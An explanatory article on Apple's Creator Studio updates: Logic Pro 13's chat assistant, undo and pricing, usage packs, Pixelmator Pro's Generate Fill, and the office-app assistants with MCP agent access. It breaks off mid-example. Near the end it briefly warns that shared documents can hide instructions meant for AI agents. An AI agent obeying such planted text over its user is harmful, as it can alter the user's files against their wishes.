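Logic Pro 13.0 for the Mac added a chat window where the user types a request in ordinary English and the assistant answers a question or changes the open project. In the examples Apple has published, the assistant operates the app but does not generate audio. It can put a drum loop from the library on a track, for instance, but no example shows it creating a voice or an instrument recording from a description.

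*Logic Pro’s November Update Adds an AI Assistant and Smarter Music Tools* (Patrick, 2026) lists the four uses Apple announced for the assistant: navigating workflows, starting songs, setting up vocal tracks and refining projects. Only Creator Studio subscribers can use the assistant.

### What users can ask for

Logic Pro already had a lot of built-in help. Apple's *Logic Pro User Guide for Mac* describes Quick Help, which shows a short explanation of the control under the pointer, and full manuals in the Help menu. Both work best for people who know roughly where to look. A beginner may know only that the singer is too quiet in some lines and too loud in others. The usual remedy is a compressor, an effect that evens out such differences. Beginners can now describe the problem to the assistant without knowing the word "compressor".

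The sample questions in Apple's *Logic Pro for Mac release notes* include how to use a compressor and how to place a microphone for an acoustic guitar. The second question is not about the software, so the assistant also gives general recording advice.

The other sample requests change something in the project or the app:

| Area | What the user can ask the assistant to do |
|---|---|
| Tracks | Create, rename, colour or group tracks |
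| Mix | Move an instrument to the left or right, add an effect, load one of its presets, reduce the treble |
| Recorded and programmed parts | Move a part to another bar, program drum hits, isolate the drums in a recording |
| Song structure | Set the time signature, add chords, mark the start of a chorus |
| Virtual musicians | Make the bass player follow the drums, make the drummer play with more intensity |
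| Recording and playback | Prepare a track for recording, start playback at a chosen bar |
| Display | Open an editor, show the tempo track |

Apple presents these as examples, so the assistant can probably do more. Apple gives no list of things it can't do.

A user starting a song might ask for 6/8 time, a chord progression, a drum loop and a chorus at bar 17. Apple's sample request for the chords, "Add a vibey chord progression", leaves the choice of chords to the assistant. This is the closest any of the examples comes to composing, but the assistant may only be picking one of the ready-made progressions Logic Pro already had.

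Refining a project also involves some judgement. Panning a guitar halfway to the left is an exact instruction, but Apple's request to "roll off some high end" doesn't specify how much treble to remove. None of the examples requires the assistant to listen to the music and judge it. Apple doesn't show anyone asking questions that are often harder, such as why a mix sounds dull or whether the vocal is too loud.

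### Setting up a track for a singer

Suppose a songwriter has finished the instrumental parts and wants to record a singer. The songwriter clicks the Assistant button in the control bar, and a window opens in the lower right corner. The songwriter can type requests or click the Dictate button and speak them.

The songwriter first asks the assistant for a track to record vocals. Apple's example is for an acoustic guitar, but Logic Pro uses an audio track for both. The songwriter then asks it to name the track Lead Vocal.

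Next, the songwriter asks the assistant to record-enable the track, which selects it for the next recording, and to turn on input monitoring, which lets the singer hear the microphone through Logic Pro. Headphones are preferable because a microphone near loudspeakers can pick up its own sound and cause feedback.

The songwriter also asks for a compressor and a reverb with a large hall preset, which makes the voice sound as if the singer were in a concert hall. Pressing Command-Return sends the request and moves keyboard focus back to the tracks. Apple's examples include the assistant starting playback but not starting a recording, so the songwriter probably has to press Record.

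iTouch.hu's *Új funkció csak előfizetéssel a Logic Pro-ban* (2026) reports that a single instruction can set up a vocal track. The requests in Apple's notes are smaller, each covering one or two of these steps, and it isn't clear how reliably the assistant handles all of them in one sentence.

Someone still has to connect the microphone, place it well and set its level so that loud notes don't distort. They will also need to adjust the compressor once the singer starts, because the right settings depend on how the singer sings.

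Apple has not explained how the assistant turns a request into a change. Assistants of this kind usually give a language model a list of the app's commands. The model picks a command and fills in the details, such as which track to rename and what to call it, and the app carries it out. If Logic Pro works this way, the result is the same as if the songwriter had used the menus, and the songwriter can adjust every setting by hand afterwards.

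### Confirming and undoing changes

Apple does not say in the release notes whether the assistant asks for confirmation before it changes a project. This hardly matters for most of the published examples, such as turning the drum tracks red. It would matter more if the assistant were deleting a recording, but none of Apple's examples involves deleting anything.

Apple also gives no separate instructions for undoing the assistant's changes. If the assistant uses the app's normal commands, the normal undo (Command-Z or Edit > Undo) should work. According to Apple's *Undo and redo edits in Logic Pro*, a guide to an older version, this reverses nearly all edits, including renaming and the creation of new channel strips, the sets of mixer controls for tracks.

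Apple's *Undo and redo Mixer and plug-in adjustments in Logic Pro* explains that users can undo changes to volume, panning and all of Logic Pro's own effects, but only some effects from other companies. They can also undo the last change to a single effect in that effect's window, without affecting anything else.

The Undo History window lists edits in order, and clicking an earlier one undoes everything after it. This would help if one request to the assistant led to several edits. Users can include mixer and effect changes in the list through a setting.

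Version 13.0 also saves the undo history with the project by default, so a songwriter who notices an unwanted change the next morning can still undo it. The conversation with the assistant reappears when the project is reopened on the same Mac, which makes it easier to work out what happened. But the conversation is not included in copies of the project, so a collaborator who receives one sees the new vocal track without the requests that produced it. Saving a copy before asking for a large change is still sensible.

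### Session Players and song generators

Logic Pro could generate music before it had the assistant. Its Session Players are virtual musicians, such as a drummer, bass player and keyboard player, that create parts for a song. The user sets the style and chords, and a software instrument plays the resulting notes.

According to *The most helpful, user-friendly versions yet*, MusicRadar's review of Logic Pro 11, users can adjust the complexity and intensity of these players' performances, how often the drummer plays fills, and the amount of swing. They can also set the lowest note the bass player can play and choose whether the keyboard player uses one hand or both.

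When a user asks for a more intense drummer, the assistant most likely just changes a control that the user could have changed by hand, and the Session Player produces the new performance.

A service such as Suno can return a finished recording, with lyrics and a singing voice, from a short description. With Logic Pro's assistant, a singer still has to perform the vocals, and the songwriter gets a project made of separate tracks and settings. This is slower, but it leaves far more of the musical decisions to the songwriter.

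### Apple's, OpenAI's and possibly Google's models

Apple has not said which company's model does what in the assistant. Patrick noted that Apple had also not clarified how much of the processing happens on the Mac. In the release notes, Apple credits Apple Intelligence for the new sound browser but names no model or supplier for the assistant.

Kirn (2026) wrote in *Logic Pro 13 gets touch right, but stumbles on "intelligent assistant"* that Google's Gemini powers the assistant. This is at best incomplete, since Apple named OpenAI in its announcement. But it may be partly true, because Apple developed its newest models with Google's help and may well be using one of them in the assistant.

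Judging by the sample requests, a small Apple model could handle simple commands, such as renaming a track, while an OpenAI model answers broad questions about recording. Alternatively, OpenAI's model might interpret every request while Apple's models do something less visible, such as screening requests. Nothing Apple has published favours either arrangement.

Users could disconnect the Mac from the internet and try different requests. Any that still worked would have to run on the Mac. Users couldn't tell from a failure whether the request relied on an OpenAI model, because Apple's own cloud models also need a connection.

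### What testers found

Voorhees gave the most favourable account in *A Closer Look at Apple’s Upcoming Creator Studio Update*. Voorhees, who edits MacStories' podcasts in Logic Pro, tested the beta for a week and edited four episodes with it. Editing had hardly changed, but the assistant was one of Voorhees's favourite new features because it answered questions about a complicated app in terms of the app's own features.

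In 2025, Voorhees used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to make a similar helper, which drew on Apple's support documents for Logic Pro. The new assistant made that helper unnecessary. This is useful evidence about the quality of the answers, but Voorhees does not report asking the assistant to change a project, and podcast editing uses only a small part of Logic Pro.

Kirn, who reviewed the update for the music technology site CDM, was much less impressed. After using the assistant, Kirn concluded that Logic Pro "stumbles" on it. Kirn praised the new touch controls as mature and uncontroversial but considered the assistant neither. Kirn also found the browser's search by description, a separate feature, inconsistent.

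The two verdicts could both be right, because an assistant can be good at explaining Logic Pro and still be disappointing at operating it. For example, it could answer a question about compressors correctly and then put the compressor on the wrong track. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often the assistant carries out requests correctly, which is what a musician would most want to know before using it on a real project.

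The web designer Jeffrey Zeldman, who also composes, used a different AI model for a similar job. Zeldman (2026) complained in *Claudine* that entering a song's chords by hand in Logic Pro's Chord Track, the row that displays them, was tedious. Logic Pro can identify chords from the notes a musician has played, but Zeldman found it made mistakes with jazz chords. MusicRadar had noted the same weakness in its review of Logic Pro 12, although it found the feature usually very effective.

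Zeldman wrote out the chords, key and tempo as text and gave them to Anthropic's Claude, which filled in the track much faster and with far fewer errors. An assistant inside Logic Pro ought to handle tasks like this. Apple's release notes show that its assistant can add chords, but in the example there, the user asks for a mood. It would be worth testing whether the assistant can accurately enter a long jazz progression that the user has already written.

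### Craft, beginners and professionals

Musicians were uneasy about AI in Logic Pro before the assistant arrived. MusicRadar thought experienced producers might dislike version 12's heavy focus on AI and the Session Players, though it still recommended the app without hesitation. Part of the worry is that people learn to arrange and mix by making many small decisions, and may learn less if software makes those decisions for them.

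This objection applies rather weakly to the assistant, because much of what it does is clerical work, such as colouring tracks, that wouldn't make anyone a better musician. The Session Players, which produce whole parts, take over much more of the musical work. The objection is stronger when someone asks for a chord progression without knowing any harmony, or for an effect without knowing what it should sound like.

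Zeldman made a similar distinction, insisting on doing the composing personally but calling saving composers tedium "a good use of AI". Anderton (2026), in *Craig Anderton’s Open Channel*, a column for the recording magazine Mix, likewise argued that AI could speed up studio work but, judging by how consumers have received it, fails at "the big picture".

A second objection is that the assistant mainly helps beginners. This is probably right for single edits, since an experienced producer can press a keyboard shortcut faster than type a sentence. Professionals may gain more from requests that affect many tracks at once, or from questions about parts of the app they rarely open. Voorhees's homemade helper shows that even regular users want that sort of help.

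Apple has replied to these concerns only in general terms. When it launched the subscription in January, Apple presented the bundle as suitable for professionals, emerging artists and students, with AI to speed up their work. *Apple Creator Studio .keyx and AI Features* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Jesse Bunch, who wrote that "our new in-app assistants" help people get things done "in record time".

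Speed is a fair reason for a professional with a deadline to use the assistant, but it doesn't address the worry about craft. How much a beginner learns depends largely on what they ask. If they ask how a compressor works, they get an explanation they can use on the next song, but if they only ask for a compressor, they may be no better at mixing afterwards.

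## Who can use the new features and what they cost

The assistants, and the OpenAI tools in Apple's office apps, require a Creator Studio subscription. According to Apple's price list, the subscription costs $12.99 a month or $129 a year, so the yearly plan saves about $27. Verified college students and educators pay $2.99 a month or $29.99 a year. People who buy an eligible new Mac or iPad get the first three months free.

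A subscriber can share the bundle with up to five relatives through Family Sharing, but the education plans cover only one person. Subscribers need a personal Apple Account, because Apple doesn't accept the Managed Apple Accounts that schools and employers issue. Schools can buy a discounted bundle of the professional apps, but it contains the one-time-purchase version of Logic Pro, which lacks the assistant.

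Subscribers who cancel can use everything until the end of the period they have paid for. After that, Keynote, Pages, Numbers and Freeform still work, but without the subscription's AI features. Musicians keep their Logic Pro projects but need to subscribe again or buy the app to work on them.

### Devices, languages and countries

The assistants have stricter system requirements than the older tools. For the older tools, the table gives the minimum for the app itself, but individual tools may need a newer system.

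| Feature | Device | Minimum system |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant in Logic Pro | Mac with Apple silicon | macOS 27 |
| Assistant in Keynote, Pages and Numbers | Mac, iPad or iPhone | macOS 27, iPadOS 27 or iOS 27 |
| Image generation in Keynote, Pages and Numbers | Mac, iPad or iPhone | macOS 26, iPadOS 26 or iOS 26 |
| Slides from text and presenter notes in Keynote | Mac, iPad or iPhone | macOS 26, iPadOS 26 or iOS 26 |
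| Image generation in Freeform | Mac, iPad or iPhone | Version 26.4 of each system |
| Image generation in Pixelmator Pro (probably OpenAI) | Mac, or an iPad with an M1, A16 or A17 Pro chip or later | macOS 26 or iPadOS 26 |

The Logic Pro assistant requires an Apple silicon Mac, macOS 27 and English, according to Apple's release notes. Users must also sign in to an Apple Account with iCloud set up. On 5 November, iTouch.hu listed the same Mac and macOS requirements but specified US English. Apple may have dropped the restriction to US English after October, or the release notes may be less precise than the announcement.

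The assistant's chip requirement excludes nobody who can open the new Logic Pro, because the whole app now needs Apple silicon. The system requirement matters more, because Logic Pro 13.0 runs on macOS 26.1 but the assistant needs a later version. Musicians often postpone system updates until they know their plug-ins will work, so some will have to wait for the assistant.

Apple doesn't list the countries where the assistant is available in the release notes. The German site Apfelpatient reported in early 2026 that the OpenAI features in the office apps worked only in regions where OpenAI's services are permitted, and that governments or network operators might restrict them further. The same limits probably apply to the assistants, since they also use OpenAI's models.

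The notes don't give a minimum age either, but Apple's *Apple Intelligence Usage Terms* include age restrictions, which parents may want to check before sharing a subscription with young children.

### The dispute over the one-time-purchase version

Apple stated the subscription requirement in a footnote to the Logic Pro release notes on 5 November. MacRumors' *Paid $200 for Logic Pro?* (2026) pointed out the same day that people who had bought the app for $199.99 would not get the assistant. According to iTouch.hu, the restriction disappointed some owners because Apple had not mentioned it when announcing the assistant in October.

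Owners had good reason to expect that they would get the assistant. In January, MusicRadar's *Apple expands Logic Pro's AI features with a Synth Player* reported that Apple would sell the new Logic Pro on its own and in the bundle. TidBITS's *Logic Pro 12.0* covered that version, which existing owners received free. A MacRumors forum thread, *Apple updates Final Cut Pro and Logic Pro with these new features*, listed the new AI musicians among the features for all Mac versions, with or without a subscription. The GarageBand Guide, a site for learning Apple's music apps, stressed that all features were identical.

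Apple wrote in an earlier edition of the release notes that the notes applied to both the one-time-purchase and Creator Studio versions.

But Apple was describing the app at the time, and none of these statements was a promise that future versions would stay the same. Apple had also advertised intelligence features "exclusive to subscribers" on its website, but in January the best-known examples were in Keynote, Pages and Numbers. Someone who owned only Logic Pro could easily have thought this didn't concern them.

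The best argument for Apple's decision is that server costs recur. Snell had accepted this as a good reason to limit the office apps' OpenAI features to subscribers. An owner who paid $199.99 once could keep sending requests for ten years, while a subscriber pays every month.

The requirements for the other new features fit this explanation. According to Apple's release notes, the assistant requires a subscription, but the new sound search runs on the device and requires only an Apple silicon Mac. Separating a drum part into individual drums doesn't require a subscription either. Owners without a subscription therefore still get a large part of the update.

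Still, recurring costs justify charging for the assistant, but not necessarily requiring a subscription to the whole bundle. Apple could have sold owners a fixed amount of use, as it began doing four days later for subscribers only. As with Super Resolution, cost is probably only part of the explanation, and Apple may also have wanted to give people another reason to subscribe.

The complaint about late notice seems stronger to me than the one about the price. Apple could easily have mentioned the requirement in October. Someone who bought Logic Pro for $199.99 between 27 October and 5 November because of the assistant would have had good reason to feel misled.

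### Monthly limits

Subscribers can't use the OpenAI features as much as they like. Early in the year Apple published minimum monthly allowances, which Tsai's *Apple Creator Studio AI Usage Limits* (2026) quotes:

- 50 images
- 50 presentations of about 8 to 10 slides each
- presenter notes for 700 slides

All three uses drew on the same allowance, so a subscriber who made 50 images might have nothing left for presentations. If the allowance covered the minimum of 50 images or 50 presentations, each one should have used at most 2% of it.

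Early tests used up the monthly allowance much faster than expected. AppleInsider's *Apple Creator Studio users are hitting generative AI usage limits* reported that one image made in Pages used 5%, a rate that would allow only 20 images a month. One presentation used 47% of Steven Troughton-Smith's allowance, more than 23 times the expected share. 9to5Mac's *Apple Creator Studio AI usage limits seem dramatically lower than promised* calculated that a subscriber could make just two presentations a month at this rate.

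Apple had warned that the exact numbers would vary with the complexity of the request and the availability of servers and the network. That would explain why some subscribers get more images than others, but not why anyone gets fewer than the 50 Apple called a minimum. Two tests from the first weeks can't show what most subscribers experienced, and a fault in the meter could have caused both results. AppleInsider noted that Apple had not commented on the difference.

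Apple's rule for the assistants is looser. How much of the limit a conversation uses depends on its complexity. A fixed number of messages would make little sense, because renaming a track is one small step, while reorganising a project may require the model to read a lot of information and make many changes.

Long conversations may also use more of the allowance. A language model usually has to process the earlier messages again with each new one, so the twentieth request in a chat can take more computing to answer than the first. Logic Pro has a Clear Chat History command that starts a new conversation. If Apple measures use by computing, clearing the history between unrelated tasks could make the allowance last longer, though Apple hasn't confirmed this.

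The looser rule is fair in principle but doesn't much help someone decide whether to subscribe. With the January numbers, a teacher who needed 30 pictures a month could compare that with the allowance, and complain if it ran out too soon. A musician can't check a rule about complexity this way. In the Logic Pro release notes, Apple writes only that usage limits may apply.

Subscribers can see how much they have used in Keynote, Pages or Numbers. On the Mac, they open the menu with the app's name, choose Intelligence Features and then Show Usage Status. On an iPad or iPhone, the same command is under the ellipsis icon in an open document. AppleInsider found in February that the figure covered all of Creator Studio. If it still does, a musician who makes a long presentation in Keynote may have less left for Logic Pro that month.

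*Learn about Apple Intelligence usage limits* describes separate limits that Apple is planning for Apple Intelligence features that rely on its own server models, including Siri, Image Playground and some photo editing tools. Users who reach one of these limits will have to wait for a time-out period to end, whereas the Creator Studio allowance resets each month. The limits will vary with the feature, the complexity of the request and demand on the system, among other things.

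Apple will charge for more access to these features too. Chen (2026), in *Logic Pro AI Pack Costs $49.99 With No Usage Details*, expects it to do so through iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plans. A subscriber could then pay separately for extra AI use in Siri and in Logic Pro.

### The Intelligence Usage Pack

In early 2026, MacMost's presenter noted that subscribers who reached their AI usage limit could not pay for more. On 9 November, Apple began selling extra usage as the Intelligence Usage Pack for $49.99. The pack is a one-time purchase, and unused usage lasts for up to 12 months, according to *Apple Starts Selling Extra AI Usage for Creator Studio* (Levytam, 2026). Apple sold it in eight countries at first. Buyers can share their subscription through Family Sharing, but not the pack.

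Reports differ on which apps the pack is for. *Apple starts offering $50 extended usage packs for AI features* (Holt, 2026) describes it as a way to keep using Logic Pro's assistant after reaching the monthly limit. *Apple’s 'intelligence usage packs' put a price on extra AI* (Chawake, 2026) also links it to Logic Pro. But *Apple Starts Selling Extra AI Usage Packs for Creator Studio* (Qureshi, 2026) refers to the Creator Studio apps in general, and Chen refers to several apps "including Logic Pro".

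All four agree on Logic Pro, so musicians can rely on that. A pack may also buy more images in Keynote, but this is less certain. Apple counted use across the whole bundle in February, so a shared pack is plausible, but anyone who wants one mainly for the office apps should check before paying.

The pack's 12 months are useful for people whose work comes in bursts. A producer might use the assistant heavily for six weeks while finishing an album, hardly use it afterwards, and then use the rest of the pack on the next project. But the pack costs nearly as much as four months of Creator Studio, which include the apps as well as four monthly allowances.

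Whether a pack is good value at that price depends on how much use it includes. As Chen points out, Apple doesn't specify this in tasks, hours of processing or tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies usually measure use. Each typical request would cost 10 cents if a pack covered 500 of them, or 1 cent if it covered 5,000. Apple has published nothing to suggest which is more likely.

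Even if Apple disclosed the size of a pack, the price of a request would vary with its complexity. Buyers could calculate their average price per request only after using up a pack, by dividing $49.99 by the number of requests they made, and the result would apply only to their own mix of requests. They can't work out the price from the subscription fee either, because the fee also covers the apps and the Content Hub.

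Adobe, whose Creative Cloud is the best-known rival to Apple's bundle, uses a clearer system. Since 2023 it has measured AI use in generative credits. Plans include a certain number of credits, and Adobe publishes how many different features use, so customers can estimate what a job will use before they start it. Video typically uses more credits than a simple image. The system is more complicated than a percentage in a menu, but Apple could publish similar figures for common tasks without changing how its own limit works.

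### What a Logic Pro user pays over two years

Suppose a musician doesn't own Logic Pro yet and expects to use it for two years. These are the US prices before tax, without the free months or the education discount:

| Option | No pack | Two packs | Assistant included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator Studio, paid monthly | $311.76 | $411.74 | Yes |
| Creator Studio, paid yearly | $258.00 | $357.98 | Yes |
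| Logic Pro bought outright | $199.99 | Not available | No |

Buying Logic Pro outright is the best option for someone who wants only that app and doesn't need the assistant. It costs $58 less than two years on the yearly plan, and the buyer still has the app in the third year, when a subscriber pays another $129. Someone who subscribes monthly will have paid more than the purchase price by the sixteenth month.

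A musician on the yearly plan who bought one pack a year would pay nearly $180, about 39% more than for the subscription alone. Two packs would add almost $100 to the subscription. Light users may never need a pack, but without published allowances it is hard to tell in advance who will need one.

Someone who wants both Logic Pro and Final Cut Pro would pay $499.98 to buy them outright, nearly as much as four years of the yearly plan. A family of six could share two years of the subscription for $43 each. College students pay $59.98 for two years on the yearly education plan, which includes the assistant and costs less than a third of the price of Logic Pro alone.

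People who already own Logic Pro get the worst deal. If they don't need the other apps, they would be paying the full $258 over two years just for the assistant. Both versions of Logic Pro can be installed on the same Mac, with different icons, so an owner can subscribe for one month at $12.99, test the assistant on a copy of a real project, and then cancel and go back to the version they own.

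## 18 November 2026: image editing, document assistants and access for outside AI agents

On 18 November Apple released most of the remaining features. *Apple Rolls Out Creator Studio Updates With MotionVFX* (Levytam, 2026) lists Generate Fill for Pixelmator Pro and the beta assistants for Pages, Numbers and Keynote. The assistants had been available on iPhone and iPad since October. On the Mac, the three office apps also gained support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets subscribers edit documents with an outside AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, instead of Apple's assistant.

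### Changing part of a picture with Generate Fill

Pixelmator Pro users had wanted a tool like this for years. In *Content Aware Fill*, a thread on the app's forum, bogheadben (2022) asked for an equivalent of the Photoshop tool of that name, and other users were still adding their support in June 2023. The Photoshop tool covers a selected area with material from elsewhere in the picture. It can remove a litter bin from a lawn by continuing the grass, but it can't add a picnic basket unless the photo already contains one. With Generate Fill, the user describes the basket and a generative model makes it.

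The image generator added to Pixelmator Pro in June makes a separate image, which the user then adds to the document, according to Apple's *Generate an image from a text description in Pixelmator Pro on Mac*. Fitting a generated basket into a photo of a lawn this way could take a lot of manual work.

Suppose a photographer wants to add a blue jug to a picture of a wooden table in evening sun. According to Voorhees, the photographer circles the place for the jug, or marks it with one of Pixelmator Pro's selection tools, and then describes the change. The app generates the edit. It probably helps to select an area larger than the jug, to leave room for its shadow.

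The jug will look out of place unless it matches the photo's lighting, camera angle, grain and blur. If the sun comes from the left, the left side of the jug should be bright and its shadow should fall to the right. If the camera was looking down at the table, the viewer should see into the jug's opening. The jug also needs about as much grain and blur as the table around it, since a smooth object in a grainy photo looks pasted in. If the model gets one of these wrong, the photographer can try again with a fuller description, such as "lit from the left".

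Even a well-matched jug may look too soft if the generated picture has fewer pixels than the area it fills. If the model returned a picture 1,000 pixels wide for an area 3,000 pixels wide in the photo, each generated pixel would cover nine pixels of the photo. Apple hasn't said what size Generate Fill produces, but Voorhees noted that users can apply Super Resolution to the generated part.

Finally, the photographer can merge the jug into an existing layer or keep it on its own layer, like a transparent sheet on top of the photo. A separate layer makes the jug easy to hide or delete later without changing the original. Moving the jug is harder, because if the generated layer includes some of the table around it, that piece moves too and its wood grain may no longer line up. Merging makes sense once the photographer is happy with the picture.

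### How a model fills a selected area

An image editor can store a selection as a mask, a second picture of the same size with one number per pixel. The number is 1 where the model should replace the photo, 0 where the photo should stay the same, and between 0 and 1 at a soft edge. The model receives the photo, the mask and the description.

Many image models use a method called diffusion. Developers add random noise to a huge number of pictures and train the model to identify that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with only noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description, until a picture is left. To fill a selected area, it starts with noise in that area only and uses the rest of the photo as a guide at every step.

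The surroundings therefore influence the jug. The model was trained on many pictures of objects on tables with shadows beside them, so it tends to produce a jug whose shadow matches the others. It doesn't usually calculate the sun's position or reconstruct the table in three dimensions, so an edit can look convincing at first glance and still contain a shadow that points the wrong way.

The app can then combine the old and new pictures. For each pixel, with *m* as the number in the mask:

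*result = m × new + (1 − m) × old*

*m* is 1 in the middle of the selection, where only the new picture shows, and 0 outside it, where the photo is unchanged. If *m* is 0.25 at a point on the edge, and the new pixel has a brightness of 200 and the old one 100, the result is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. This mixing blends the jug into the table without a hard border.

This would prevent the problem Snell had in January, when a request to change one thing in a photo also altered other parts of it. Some image models redraw the whole picture even for a small change, but an app can discard any changes outside the mask.

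Apple appears not to have said whether Pixelmator Pro does this, or how its model works. In the announcement, which Tsai quotes, Apple says only that the tool "lets creators transform selected areas of an image using natural language". Users can check for unwanted changes by placing the original photo over the edited one and setting the top layer's blending mode to Difference. Identical pixels turn black, so any change outside the selection shows up as a lighter patch.

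Cornelißen (2026), in *Apple öffnet Pages, Numbers und Keynote per MCP*, reported on 21 November that, according to Apple, the image features use Google's Gemini. This contradicts Miranda, who had attributed Pixelmator Pro's new AI to OpenAI. I give the later report more weight because it cites Apple's support page on the subscription's AI features. The report also makes it less likely that the other image tools still use OpenAI's models. But Cornelißen doesn't mention Generate Fill specifically, and "Gemini" may be shorthand for the image model that Apple developed with Google's help.

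Adobe's Photoshop has had a similar tool, Generative Fill, since 2023, and it is in some ways more flexible than Apple's. It offers several variations for each request and puts the result on a separate layer. In 2025 Adobe began letting users choose other companies' models, including one of Google's. Apple's tool gives Pixelmator Pro users roughly the same basic ability without a second subscription. Nobody appears to have published a careful comparison of the two on the same photos, so it isn't clear which produces better fills.

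### One task in each office app

Keynote, Pages and Numbers already had AI tools with fixed purposes. For example, clicking Slide Clean Up tidies a slide in Keynote. With the assistant, users type what they want done. *Pages, Keynote und Numbers 16.0* (Bergmann, 2026) lists what the assistant can do in each app, based on Apple's release notes.

In Keynote, the assistant can build and refine slides, add animations and write presenter notes. For example, if a slide explains how to open a café in four long bullet points, the user could ask the assistant to make it less crowded and have the steps appear one at a time. A good result would have four short labels, the explanations in the presenter notes, and an animation that brings in the next step with each click.

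The user should play this slide before presenting it, because a still view doesn't show whether the steps appear in the right order. If the assistant uses Keynote's ordinary animations, as it presumably does, the user can reorder them by hand in Keynote's Build Order window.

In Pages, the assistant can write a first draft, revise and structure a text, adjust its tone, and make images and shapes. An author might ask it to move the recommendation in a four-page report from the end to the beginning and group the remaining points under headings. Restructuring a report is riskier than correcting its spelling because its sentences depend on each other. A phrase such as "for the reasons given above" is wrong once the reasons come below, and a model that shortens a paragraph while moving it may drop a number or a caveat.

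In Numbers, the assistant can create tables, write formulas and suggest suitable charts. If a table contains the monthly sales of three shops over a year and the owner wants to see which shop is growing, a line chart with one line per shop would be suitable. A pie chart would show each shop's share of total sales but not its growth. If the owner asks only for "a chart", the assistant has to guess whether to show growth or share, so it is better to specify this in the request.

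Bergmann expected in October that Numbers would benefit most, because many people struggle with formulas. That seems right to me, and the results in Numbers are also easier to check. An ordinary Numbers chart takes its values from the table, so the assistant may pick the wrong rows but is unlikely to draw a line at the wrong height. The user can also read a formula, and Numbers does the arithmetic. If the assistant writes in the chat that sales rose by 14%, the user has no formula to inspect and would have to calculate the figure separately to check it.

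All three assistants can also look up current information and put it into the document. When Voorhees asked the assistant in Pages about Logic Pro, it searched the web and returned a short summary with links to Apple's product pages. Voorhees thought this could be useful for research while working on a document, and also found the assistants great for help with the apps.

The test was easy because Apple publishes a lot about Logic Pro. The result is weak evidence of how well an assistant would handle less familiar subjects or the editing tasks above, which require it to understand a document and change it without damaging it. The links are still useful because readers can check a claim before putting it in their report.

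### What the assistant reads and how to check its changes

Apple says the assistants "understand document context". According to Bergmann's account of version 16.0, this means they use the content of the open file. Someone writing a four-page report can refer to "the second section" or "the table with the costs" without pasting the text into the chat.

It isn't clear whether this context includes comments, presenter notes or earlier versions of a passage. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an app may have to send it only part of a very long document. To check whether the assistant has read everything, an author can ask about a detail that appears only on the last page.

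Apple's overview of the subscription has no instructions for reviewing the assistant's changes. Undo probably works, as it should in Logic Pro, but it is inconvenient if the user notices a mistake twenty edits later. Duplicating the file first is safer, and the user can then read the two versions side by side. Pages can also track changes, marking each insertion and deletion for someone to accept or reject. Trying this on a single paragraph would show whether Pages marks the assistant's edits too.

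Users can report a wrong or inappropriate answer through the More button at the top of the assistant's window, which they can also use to see their usage figures.

Since 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in Word has shown users its draft and let them keep it, discard it or ask for another. Google's writing tool in Docs also lets users look at a text before they insert it. This step is useful because people often stop checking text once it is in their document. Apple could do the same, and if its assistant already works this way, Apple should say so more prominently.

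Other office software already had AI tools similar to Apple's assistants. MacTechNews' *iWork-Apps jetzt mit KI-Assistenten*, published the day after the October release, compared them with tools such as Claude in Microsoft's Office programs. Apple's assistants are new mainly for people who prefer Apple's apps and until now had to copy text into a chatbot and back.

Some Apple users objected to the Creator Studio apps having their own assistant. Benjamin Mayo, in a post quoted by Tsai, found this "very odd" and thought that Siri AI, Apple's new version of Siri, should do the work, with a subscription unlocking the extra abilities. Users of a current Mac now have two Apple assistants and need to remember which one can edit a slide.

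A separate assistant does have a practical advantage in the EU, where a regulatory dispute has made Siri AI unavailable on iPhones and iPads. MacTechNews noted that the dispute didn't seem to affect the assistants in the office apps. EU users can't benefit much yet, though, unless they are happy to work in US English.

In another post that Tsai quotes, the developer Nick Lockwood objected to the price. Lockwood argued that Apple's customers pay more for hardware on the understanding that the extra money funds excellent software, and that Apple now expects each app to make its own profit. Apple's charge is not unusual, since Microsoft and Google also reserve many of their office AI tools for paying customers, but this only partly answers Lockwood's complaint that Apple used to be different.

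### How an outside agent works in a document

MCP lets an agent work directly in the open document. Before, someone who wanted Claude to improve a presentation usually had to copy its text into a chat and paste the answer back, losing the layout.

MCP connects two programs: a server, which offers a set of actions in an app, and a client, which is part of the agent and requests those actions. The server can run on the user's own computer and doesn't have to involve the internet. Voorhees found that Apple's office apps work this way, in a passage of the November review that Tsai quotes.

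Sketch's *MCP Server*, the documentation for a Mac design app, explains that when an agent connects, the server gives the client a list of available actions, which MCP calls tools, with instructions for using them. The client adds this information to the text that the AI model receives, so the model doesn't need special training for Sketch or Keynote.

Apple already used MCP in Safari. In WebKit's *Introducing the Safari MCP server for web developers*, a developer tells an agent that something is broken on a page about flights. The agent examines the page in Safari, finds two bugs and offers to fix them. The server runs on the developer's computer and makes no network connections of its own. But the agent may use a model on the internet, so a document can leave the Mac even when the server is local.

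Apple doesn't say which agents work with its office apps, according to Cornelißen, but the German news site heise named ChatGPT, Claude and Hermes Agent. Hermes Agent can run with a model on the user's own computer. Users will probably need an agent installed on their Mac. Jedit Pro (2026), the documentation for a text editor with its own MCP server, stated in May that the web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini could not connect to a server on the user's computer, and that Claude's apps were practically the only ones with a graphical interface that did so reliably. Support may have improved since.

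The user normally has to add the server to the agent's settings before the agent can use it. Many agents then request approval before using a tool, and the user can grant it once or permanently. In Xcode, Apple also requires the developer's permission each time an outside agent requests access. It is less clear what permissions Keynote, Pages and Numbers require, particularly whether a user can let an agent read a document without letting it make changes.

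This distinction would be useful because an agent that misunderstands a contract could change it if it has permission to edit. Documents from other people can also contain hidden instructions meant for AI models, which an agent might follow instead of the user's. Until Apple explains the permissions more fully, it is sensible to approve edits one at a time and work on a copy.

### An example from request to edited file

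Suppose a project manager has a Keynote presentation for Monday's meeting. Slide 4 contains a table of tasks and their due dates, and the current dates are in a file from the company's ticket system. The manager asks Claude to update the table and add a slide that lists the late tasks. The work might go as follows:

1. The manager opens the presentation in Keynote. David Sparks, who tested the feature for the site MacSparky and whom Tsai quotes, found that the app must be open. If it has several windows open, the agent has to identify the one to work on.
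2. Claude connects to Keynote's server and receives the list of actions.
3. It requests the contents of slide 4, and Keynote returns the table.
4. It reads the ticket file and compares the two. Two dates have changed, and one task is late.
5. It tells Keynote to replace the two dates, to add a slide after slide 4 and to write the name of the late task on it.
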